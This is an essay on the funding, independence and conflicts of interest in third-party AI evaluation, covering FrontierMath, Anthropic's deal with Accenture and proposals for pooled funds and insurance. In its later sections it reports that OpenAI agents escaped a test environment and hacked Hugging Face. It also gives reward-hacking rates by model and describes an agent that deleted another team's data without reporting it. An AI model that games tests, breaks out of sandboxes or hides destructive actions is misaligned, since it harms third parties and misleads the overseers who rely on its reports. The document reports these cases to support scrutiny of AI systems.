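# Who should test AI systems: vendor-funded evaluation, independent evaluators and the measurement of professional work

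## What AI evaluation is and who pays for it now

AI evaluation is the structured testing of AI systems. An evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results to learn what the system can do, how it tends to behave or whether its safeguards hold. Few people outside the companies that build AI can judge a model in any other way. Those companies run most of the tests they cite when they release a model, and they have an interest in good results. This has led to a dispute over who else should test AI, who should pay these outside evaluators, and how much the companies should let them see and publish.

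A vendor is any company that sells AI models or products built on them. A developer is a vendor that trains its own models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a system and is neither its developer nor owned by its developer.

### Benchmarks, holdout sets and system cards

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A computer can mark a multiple-choice benchmark against an answer key. A task such as drafting a contract clause has many acceptable answers, so a person or another language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union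 advise evaluators to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. They also advise attention to construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A quiz on legal rules, for instance, may measure recall but reveal little about whether a system can advise a client.

Benchmarks become less reliable over time because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can include the benchmark questions. A model can then score well without the ability that the questions should test, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual defence is a holdout set, a group of tasks that the benchmark's owner keeps from developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark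 Performance*. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map* sets a goal of hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

Keeping a benchmark private stops developers from preparing for it, but doesn't fix a benchmark that rewards the wrong abilities. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six model providers and 51 groups of users, and compared public benchmarks with private ones. On most benchmarks, privacy narrowed the gap between a model's score and user satisfaction. On a few it widened the gap, because the private version gave more credit to abilities that those users needed less. Dave and colleagues stress that the simulation is a source of hypotheses. No one has shown the same effect in the real market.

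Developers commonly publish a system card when they release a model. The card reports on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and includes test results, some of which come from outsiders. An audit goes further than test scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic examination of a company's records, technologies and claims, and argue that auditors of the most advanced developers need deep access to non-public information. A benchmark score can be accurate even if nobody has checked the company's claims about its security or its release decisions.

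### Who relies on the results

Buyers of AI systems use evaluation results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. A hospital or a law firm can't easily assess a model's abilities for itself, so it relies on published scores instead. Economists call a product whose quality is this hard for buyers to judge a credence good.

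Regulators are in a similar position, since they see public scores, reports and incidents but not what happens inside the company. Some now include outside testing in their rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes third-party evaluation, and that a measure in Illinois, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. SB 315 makes the audit compulsory, but the developer still hires the auditor, so the commercial relationship between them remains.

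Investors and insurers have money at stake. Investors tend to favour developers whose systems score well, which makes a high score worth more and gives developers another reason to train for the test. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and Brundage and colleagues think that credible audits could supply the data insurers need to price those harms. They also warn of adverse selection: if nobody can verify safety claims, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions.

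All these readers usually have only one report to rely on. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several parties had, 7.2% of the pairings showed a difference of more than 5%. In a much smaller set of 181 cases where different organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 differed by that much. These gaps may reflect random variation, which the 5% threshold ignores, or different test settings, so they don't prove that anyone cheated. Readers can seldom find out the cause. On 180 pairings with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries gave only 16.6% of them.

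### Six roles, six possible conflicts of interest

An evaluation involves at least six roles: someone pays for it, writes the tasks, owns them, runs the test, grants access to the model and approves publication. A developer that scores its own model on its own tasks and publishes the results in its own system card fills all six. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, telling a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluation divides the roles among different parties, and each role gives its holder a different kind of influence.

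Whoever pays can choose the evaluator and decline to hire it again. When the payer is the company being tested, the arrangement is called "auditee pays".

Whoever writes the tasks decides what counts as good performance. That influence is already concentrated in rather few institutions. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) measures the influence of 424 institutions behind benchmarks and reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one institution has all the influence. More than 300 of the institutions each hold less than 0.1% of the total.

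The tasks may belong to yet another party, who can license them, withdraw them or let a developer see them early. Data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor sell training data and expert labour to developers, so a supplier that also owns a benchmark ranks its own customers.

Running a test takes a good deal of judgement. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and poor choices can badly misstate what the model can do. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that the distinction between writing a test and running it is not always clear. Even a careful outside evaluator relies on the developer, because a provider may serve a faulty version of its model without anyone noticing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to guard against this by comparing their results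 with the developer's scores or other published ones.

The developer usually keeps the last two roles, access and publication. To see why they matter, suppose a university centre tests an AI system that drafts legal advice. A foundation pays, and the centre's own lawyers write 300 questions and keep them on the centre's servers, so payment, authorship and ownership are all independent of the developer. But the system is not yet on sale, so the centre can use it only through an account that the developer has opened for ten days and can close at will. The contract also gives the developer a redaction right, the power to remove material from the report before publication. The centre finds that one answer in eight cites a court case that doesn't exist, and the developer removes the figure as confidential. The centre truthfully states in the published report that no AI company funded the work,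 but readers never learn the main result. A consultancy paid by the developer could have published the figure if its contract barred the developer from editing the report.

Real organisations are mixed in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use access and large amounts of free model usage that the companies provide. METR deserves some credit for acknowledging in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise.

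*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access the test needs. In one of its cases, a 2025 joint international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. There is no published record of Kenya running a model. In this test, two other joint tests and twelve African evaluation projects, authority over design without authority over resources never brought more than partial independence.

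The sample is small and comes from published documents, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but the coding rule is useful. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that rule, METR controls its budget but only part of its supply of model usage.

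### Who pays now

The most direct evidence comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study. It traced every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68%, or roughly 350, were internal.

The remaining 165 or so came from a small group of third parties, and the same ones appeared across developers. In some cases, developers funded the evaluators that helped test their systems. Funding more broadly came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators had been matched at random.

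The funding of one evaluator, Epoch AI, is an example of such concentration. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, totalling about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with a stated amount total little more than $2 million. Epoch AI also lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI (including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath), Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. A foundation has no model to sell, so dependence on a donor is a different problem from dependence on a developer. But a field with one main donor will tend to study what that donor finds important, and several evaluators could lose their funding at once.

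The mapping study's researchers acknowledge that they could see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed company payments would make the third parties look more independent than they are, while unlisted small donors would make the funding look too concentrated. The study also deliberately excludes tests that developers ran but did not cite, and most of what outsiders do after a release. Its count treats a short quiz the same as an investigation lasting months.

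The 68% therefore describes system cards, not all AI testing. Reuel and colleagues' collection also includes public leaderboards and community contributions, and there the developer was the only source in just 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Developers supply most of the evidence available on the day a model comes out, when many buyers and journalists form their view of it.

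*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. This fairly describes commissioned work, but it doesn't hold for every evaluator, and METR is an exception.

### Three positions

Some think developers should keep paying for outside tests, with safeguards for the evaluator's independence, because they have the money, the models and the technical knowledge. Others want evaluators to take no money from the companies they test and rely instead on donations or a pooled fund, which collects money from many companies and pays evaluators through a separate body. Still others want governments to set the rules and either run the tests or license the evaluators, because a government can compel a company to cooperate.

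The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, takes a position close to the developers' in this debate. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise, "where appropriate". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for a pooled fund. Many proposals are hybrids. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors and a nonprofit to oversee them under government-approved standards. They also call for an urgent search for alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits.

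The disagreement is partly factual, about whether and how much payment changes what evaluators find. It is also about power, because an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still need the developer's goodwill to get access to an unreleased model, and someone must have the final say over what is published. The international network's guide for evaluators does not cover whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level. Testing this requires experts such as lawyers, doctors and accountants, who are expensive and whose time developers already pay for. If the public wants someone other than developers to run such tests, it has to decide whether to spend public money on them and which institution could keep them secret, up to date and funded beyond a single grant.

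## The case for evaluation funded by developers, with safeguards

People who defend developer funding start with the cost of testing. A serious test of a new model needs specialists to write the tasks, engineers to run them and a lot of computing power. Developers can pay for these, and they have the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a standing offer to pay every outside assessor, in money or free model use, because the company wants the field to have stable funding. Some assessors decline the payment, and OpenAI says that it never depends on the result.

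The Frontier Model Forum considers it especially useful for an outsider to repeat a developer's tests when a model has only narrowly stayed below a danger threshold. It wants outside work to complement internal testing rather than replace it. It considers qualified people scarce and thinks the field can't reach the necessary size without a clear way to pay them. But its idea of independence is rather loose, since it would let a developer's own staff carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the first tests, and it sets no rule on who may pay whom.

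Some tests are hard to run outside a developer. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous in biology or hacking. Testing this meant retraining the model, which required infrastructure that few outsiders have. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can find flaws in a test's design but, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, they can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

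Developers also need accurate tests for their own use. A company choosing between two ways of training a model will waste a great deal of money if its tests reward memorised answers. The argument that developers and the public therefore want the same thing seems to me only half right, because a developer also wants to publish high scores, and it can do that while keeping accurate results private if it controls which results are released.

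Timing is another good reason to let developers pay for evaluation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, lists four models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 12 and 18 November 2026. If evaluators had to wait for funding from donors or governments, they would test fewer models like these before people started using them. Timing is a weaker reason to let each developer choose its own evaluator, since companies could pay into a fund and let someone else choose.

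Payment still creates a conflict of interest, and the usual proposal is to limit it with three safeguards. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict, a holdout set limits the developer's ability to prepare for the test, and editorial freedom lets the evaluator publish a bad result. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, began with a good deal of editorial freedom but very little disclosure or holdout protection.

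### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems to avoid contamination. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch AI disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which it published after an outcry over the arrangement.

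OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December.

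That announcement drew a lot of attention to FrontierMath. According to Meyer (2025), in *Manipulative and disgraceful*, earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored under 2%, and OpenAI reported just over 25% for o3. A contractor then complained publicly that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later admitted that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that many of them still hadn't known.

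Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Even a written one would not have been enough, because a developer can exploit a benchmark without training on it. It can test dozens of experimental versions of a model, keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit the model to the benchmark. OpenAI had the problems and could do this at will, while its competitors could not. No proof emerged that OpenAI broke its promise or tuned o3 in this way, but nobody outside the company could check.

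The holdout set should have helped, but it wasn't finished. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch AI already had it, while Epoch AI's fuller account described a set of 50 problems it was still finalising. OpenAI would own these too and would receive the questions without the solutions, though a company with good mathematicians could work out at least some of them.

Fifty problems is also a small sample. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If the other 50 are equally hard and exposure made no difference, the model's score on them would fall between about 12% and 38% in 95 cases out of 100. A holdout score of 5% would therefore be a clear warning, but a score of 18% could easily be due to chance, so it would not show whether exposure had added seven points to the main result.

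When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software, or an earlier and smaller set of problems. The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI had shown in December. Still, the 25% score was misleading as a description of the product on sale.

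The retest supports the case for developer funding. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI, but the contract let Epoch AI publish, and it published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's. Epoch AI's mistakes were to accept secrecy about the sponsor and to let the sponsor own the test.

Epoch AI mainly addressed the first mistake. It promised to tell all future contributors about company funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It did not promise in that statement to keep ownership of its benchmarks, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems.

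That harder set, Tier 4, can no longer separate the best models. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. The test took specialists months to write and lasted about fourteen months, so any funder who wants to replace developers will have to keep paying for new tests.

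### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, and $200 million is about four times the total Epoch AI has received from its main donor since 2022.

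Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's statement that they expect to invest it. The money is for building capacity, so it would be wrong to read all of Anthropic's share as a fee to Accenture.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards, follow decisions about training and release, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

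Accenture already had a large business built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). TechInformed reported that Accenture would also make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers, which was Anthropic's largest deployment of the tool.

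Accenture has two reasons to evaluate Anthropic's models leniently. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales of Claude projects. The second reason would remain even if a foundation or a government paid for all the testing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It names Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators, along with the nonprofits SecureBio and METR, though METR works on different terms. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small evaluator with one big client could not. But a firm that doesn't depend on Anthropic financially can still want Claude to succeed. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement,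 so investors seem to have thought the relationship valuable.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, when Anthropic announced the deal, it said the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it would pay directly because neither exists yet. This is candid, but it means the agreement supports developer funding only as a temporary measure. Five years of joint investment may make that measure hard to give up, because Accenture would have built a business around it and Anthropic would have got used to choosing its evaluator.

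### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Defenders of commercial evaluation also argue that clients pay for evaluations because other people trust the results, so an evaluator that flatters its clients will eventually lose that trust and its business. Accountants and laboratories make similar arguments about their own work.

The argument depends on someone noticing when an evaluator softens a report. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from a developer that will leave after a harsh report, and would lose $20 million of future work if readers caught it softening one. Softening the report then pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in ten. For most published AI tests that chance looks low because, as Reuel and colleagues' figures show, readers usually have no second result that could expose a generous first one. Readers learned of the FrontierMath arrangement through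 a contractor's complaint, not by comparing scores.

When developers pay for their own evaluations, they are the evaluator's customers, and a developer that wants lenient treatment may prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. Reputation works better as a safeguard if buyers, insurers or regulators can refuse reports from evaluators they distrust. Otherwise, an evaluator could lose researchers' respect and still keep its clients.

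Gray Swan's tracker offers some evidence on whether commercial evaluators publish results that developers dislike. It launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, keeps the test items private and says it publishes every result.

One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a trick that earns a good score without doing the job properly. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Gray Swan's own scenarios are more ordinary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It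 deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

A commercial evaluator will sometimes publish results that embarrass a large developer. Gray Swan published a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and named the model, though the company probably did not welcome the figure. That was the worst result, followed by 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took all of the first seven places.

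It is harder to tell whether Gray Swan will embarrass a paying client. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but names no clients or funders, so a reader of the rankings can't tell who pays Gray Swan. The page's latest list of changes mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward hacking benchmark, which could acknowledge help with the tasks or mean something else.

Gray Swan works closely with at least one of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on an Anthropic system card, describes the firm as a research partner that tests Anthropic's models for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. During the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in the benchmark, and Anthropic's model had the best results. Correcting a faulty test is right, but a developer that takes part will look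 hardest at the errors that lowered its own score, and its competitors may have no chance to do the same.

None of this proves that Gray Swan favoured anyone, or even that Anthropic paid for the work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may cheat less. The poor results for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would be strong evidence of Gray Swan's independence if either company were a major client, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

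A security company also benefits from alarming results, because they help it sell protection. The tracker includes results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be grading its own product alongside other companies'. Replacing developers' funding with other income wouldn't remove that conflict.

### What outsiders can check

Disclosure of funding is among the easier safeguards to check. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how specific it can be. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no revenue from the developers themselves, and when it last updated the policy it had carried out no paid evaluations. It promises to label any future ones and to require the developer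 to do the same. Outsiders still have to trust Transluce's figures, but an auditor with access to its accounts could detect a false one. Readers who think the combined 38% is too much can also act on that figure, which they couldn't do with a general assurance of independence.

A second test is an even better check once a model is on sale. Epoch AI found that the released o3 scored about 10% without needing to know how OpenAI had obtained 25%. This check doesn't work for a model that the developer has withdrawn or never released, and those are the cases in which an embedded evaluator's report matters most.

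Outsiders can check only some facts about a holdout set. The evaluator can publish its size, who owns it and which parts the developer may see, but can't publish the tasks without making them useless as a holdout. To run the test, the evaluator also usually has to send the questions to a model on the developer's computers and rely on the developer not to keep and study them.

Editorial freedom has a similar limit. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which require assessors to submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts give readers more information than most have about most evaluations, but readers still can't see whether OpenAI has blocked a report or whether an assessor has left out a paragraph because it expected a refusal.

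OpenAI's statement that payment never depends on results has to be taken mostly on trust, and it would offer limited comfort even if everyone believed it, because a developer that dislikes a harsh report can pay the full fee and hire someone else next time. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that the standard can't stop developers from using future access as leverage over current findings and that its employment check misses pending job offers. The rules could require evaluators to declare job offers, but a disclosure form won't show whether an evaluator is worried about the next contract. Outsiders could at least look for signs of punishment by checking whether evaluators who published harsh findings about one model still appear in the system card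 for the next.

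## The case for evaluators who take no money from those they test

An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften its report, and disclosing the payment doesn't remove that reason. Readers learn that the report may be too favorable, but not by how much. Suppose a consultancy finds that a medical model gives dangerous advice in 12 cases out of 100, four of them debatable. Without lying, it could count those four as passes, report eight dangerous cases, and name the developer as its client on the first page. A reader who wanted to correct for the conflict of interest couldn't tell whether the real number was eight, 12 or 20.

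Testing is full of close calls like these, and an evaluator who wants to keep a client can settle each one in the client's favour without noticing the pattern. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a rule against tying pay to results doesn't prevent this, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying evaluators by the end of 2026.

Spreading the work over many clients would weaken the link. Under a common benchmark in other kinds of auditing, a client threatens a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and 11 to stay under 10%. Few developers buy outside tests, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the usual thresholds may be hard to meet.

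FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, limits revenue from all for-profit developers combined to 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It could lose all of these clients and keep at least 90% of its income. But for each $1 million of work it sells to developers, it has to find at least $9 million elsewhere, so other funders still have to pay for most of the testing.

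FAR.AI charges developers market rates where it can, because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. Apollo Research goes further in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), generally asking for fair market pay from anyone whose models it tests, at least until better mechanisms exist. It also refuses fees that depend on the outcome and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company. Both organisations have a point, because when a charity tests a model for nothing, its donors pay for quality control at some of the most valuable companies in the world. The best answer is to make developers pay without letting them choose the evaluator.

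### Donors

The simplest alternative is philanthropy. A foundation or a rich individual funds an evaluator without ordering a particular report, and the evaluator decides what to test. METR has used this freedom to test several DeepSeek and Qwen models from China without a request or any involvement from their developers.

Donor funding doesn't always make an evaluator independent of the company it examines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Donors had paid to build up Redwood, but OpenAI still chose who would investigate it.

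Philanthropic funding is also increasingly tied to AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The concern is reasonable, although the $40 billion is a forecast for all causes and evaluators would receive only a small part of it. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares loses money if an evaluator finds something alarming in Claude, and may gain if the evaluator finds it in a competitor's model. A serious accident could also lower share prices and donations just when the public wanted more testing.

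Evaluators can also acquire a financial interest in the AI industry by investing in it directly. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning for a group that studies the growth of AI, but it is awkward because Epoch AI also publishes test scores for companies in that industry.

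Donors' priorities also leave gaps in testing. An accountant can't use METR's work on the loss of control over AI agents to judge whether a model can prepare a tax return. Unless donors come to care about testing professional work, or taxpayers fund the testing, evaluators of that work will need another source of income.

### A pooled fund or a levy

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie tell this story in Tech Policy Press to support their plan for an AI Assessment Fund. But AI developers have a somewhat weaker reason to want strict inspectors than brewers did. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost the brewery, whereas much of the harm from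 a model's bad medical advice falls on the patient.

Under the plan, leading AI companies would pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Those assigned to a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Researchers used a central pool of this kind to pay pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

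Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, which would mean contributions of $9.5 million to $50 million. The largest companies have since raised their spending, and their contributions would rise in proportion. A company that spent $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million, and four such companies would owe $400 million in total.

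Evaluators' budgets are small by comparison. METR's was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's charity database entry *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. The smallest contribution in the original range would have covered all of it, and $400 million would pay for almost 50 such organisations. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, has only £66 million a year. Developers can afford the fund, since one company's $100 million would be half of what Anthropic expects to invest each year under its agreement with Accenture.

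Spending the money well would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. A fund with $400 million a year would run out of qualified people to hire long before it had spent the money. It could start by training more evaluators, or by paying lawyers and doctors to write and grade tests in their own fields, though the plan is mainly about severe risks.

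The formula also has two gaps. Capital spending includes the data centres a company builds but generally leaves out computing power it rents by the hour, so a developer that rents most of its computing power could owe very little. A company that uses the same data centres for AI and for its other products could also argue that only a small part of the cost counts as AI development. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing for AI, whether bought or rented, would close the first gap but not the second.

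The fund would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator after a harsh report, but a large contributor could still threaten to leave. If four companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the fund a quarter of its income, well above the 15% at which auditors start to worry about a single client. The contributors would also share some interests. They might all prefer tests on which every leading model does well, or requirements that only a large company can afford to meet.

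A compulsory levy would fix the first of these problems, because a developer couldn't stop paying when it disliked a result. Brundage and colleagues mention levies run by an industry body or an independent entity, and think even a small one could support much more auditing. Whoever ran the levy would select the evaluators, so developers would have good reason to lobby over its rules and board. The levy would also need a law before it could collect anything. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. That would be convenient, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose its accreditation and income together.

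### Insurers and business customers

Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate tests than donors or developers do. An insurer that sells a developer liability insurance has to pay when the developer's model causes harm the policy covers, so it may lose money if it hires a lenient evaluator. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for making this insurance compulsory. The insurer would choose an evaluator or do the evaluation itself, then use the findings to set the developer's premium.

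The Institute for Law and AI lists other ways insurers can change a client's behaviour: they can make safety standards a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practices, audit clients or monitor them directly, and refuse claims. A developer can ignore a charity's critical report more easily than a higher premium.

But an insurer cares about the losses it will have to cover, and these can be much smaller than the harm. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount whether a model causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that would distinguish the two. It may also keep the results secret, because they help it price policies better than its competitors. And since insurers compete for clients, some may assess a developer too leniently to win its business, although they would later pay for that mistake in claims.

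Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers pulling back. A law that required developers to buy cover nobody offered would in effect ban their products. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of building the most advanced models. The risks of using AI in professional work are mostly everyday ones. A malpractice insurer already pays when a lawyer misses a deadline or a doctor misreads a scan, so it would have good reason to find out whether an AI system makes those mistakes more often.

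Business customers could also pay. If 300 law firms each put $20,000 a year into a joint testing service, they would raise $6 million a year, about three quarters of METR's 2025 budget, and would select the evaluator through a committee. Epoch AI already does something similar on a small scale, selling research and advice to investment firms and an electricity research institute. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge and puts any profit into its public work.

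Customers want to know whether a product will help them, so they are good judges of its usefulness but poorly placed to protect other people. A bank would pay to learn whether a lending model loses it money, but might care less about how many creditworthy applicants the model turns away. A firm that has already bought a system and praised it to clients may not want to hear that it works badly. Customer funding also creates a free-rider problem, because firms that paid nothing can read any results the evaluation service publishes. If the service keeps its results private, patients, clients and smaller firms get no benefit.

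### How METR and Transluce apply the rule

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, its risk assessments or its reviews of developers' own risk reports. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small income from a technical contract with the European AI Office. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of AI developers. It had earlier been open to them, as Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations to METR, as long as senior decision-makers gave nothing and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

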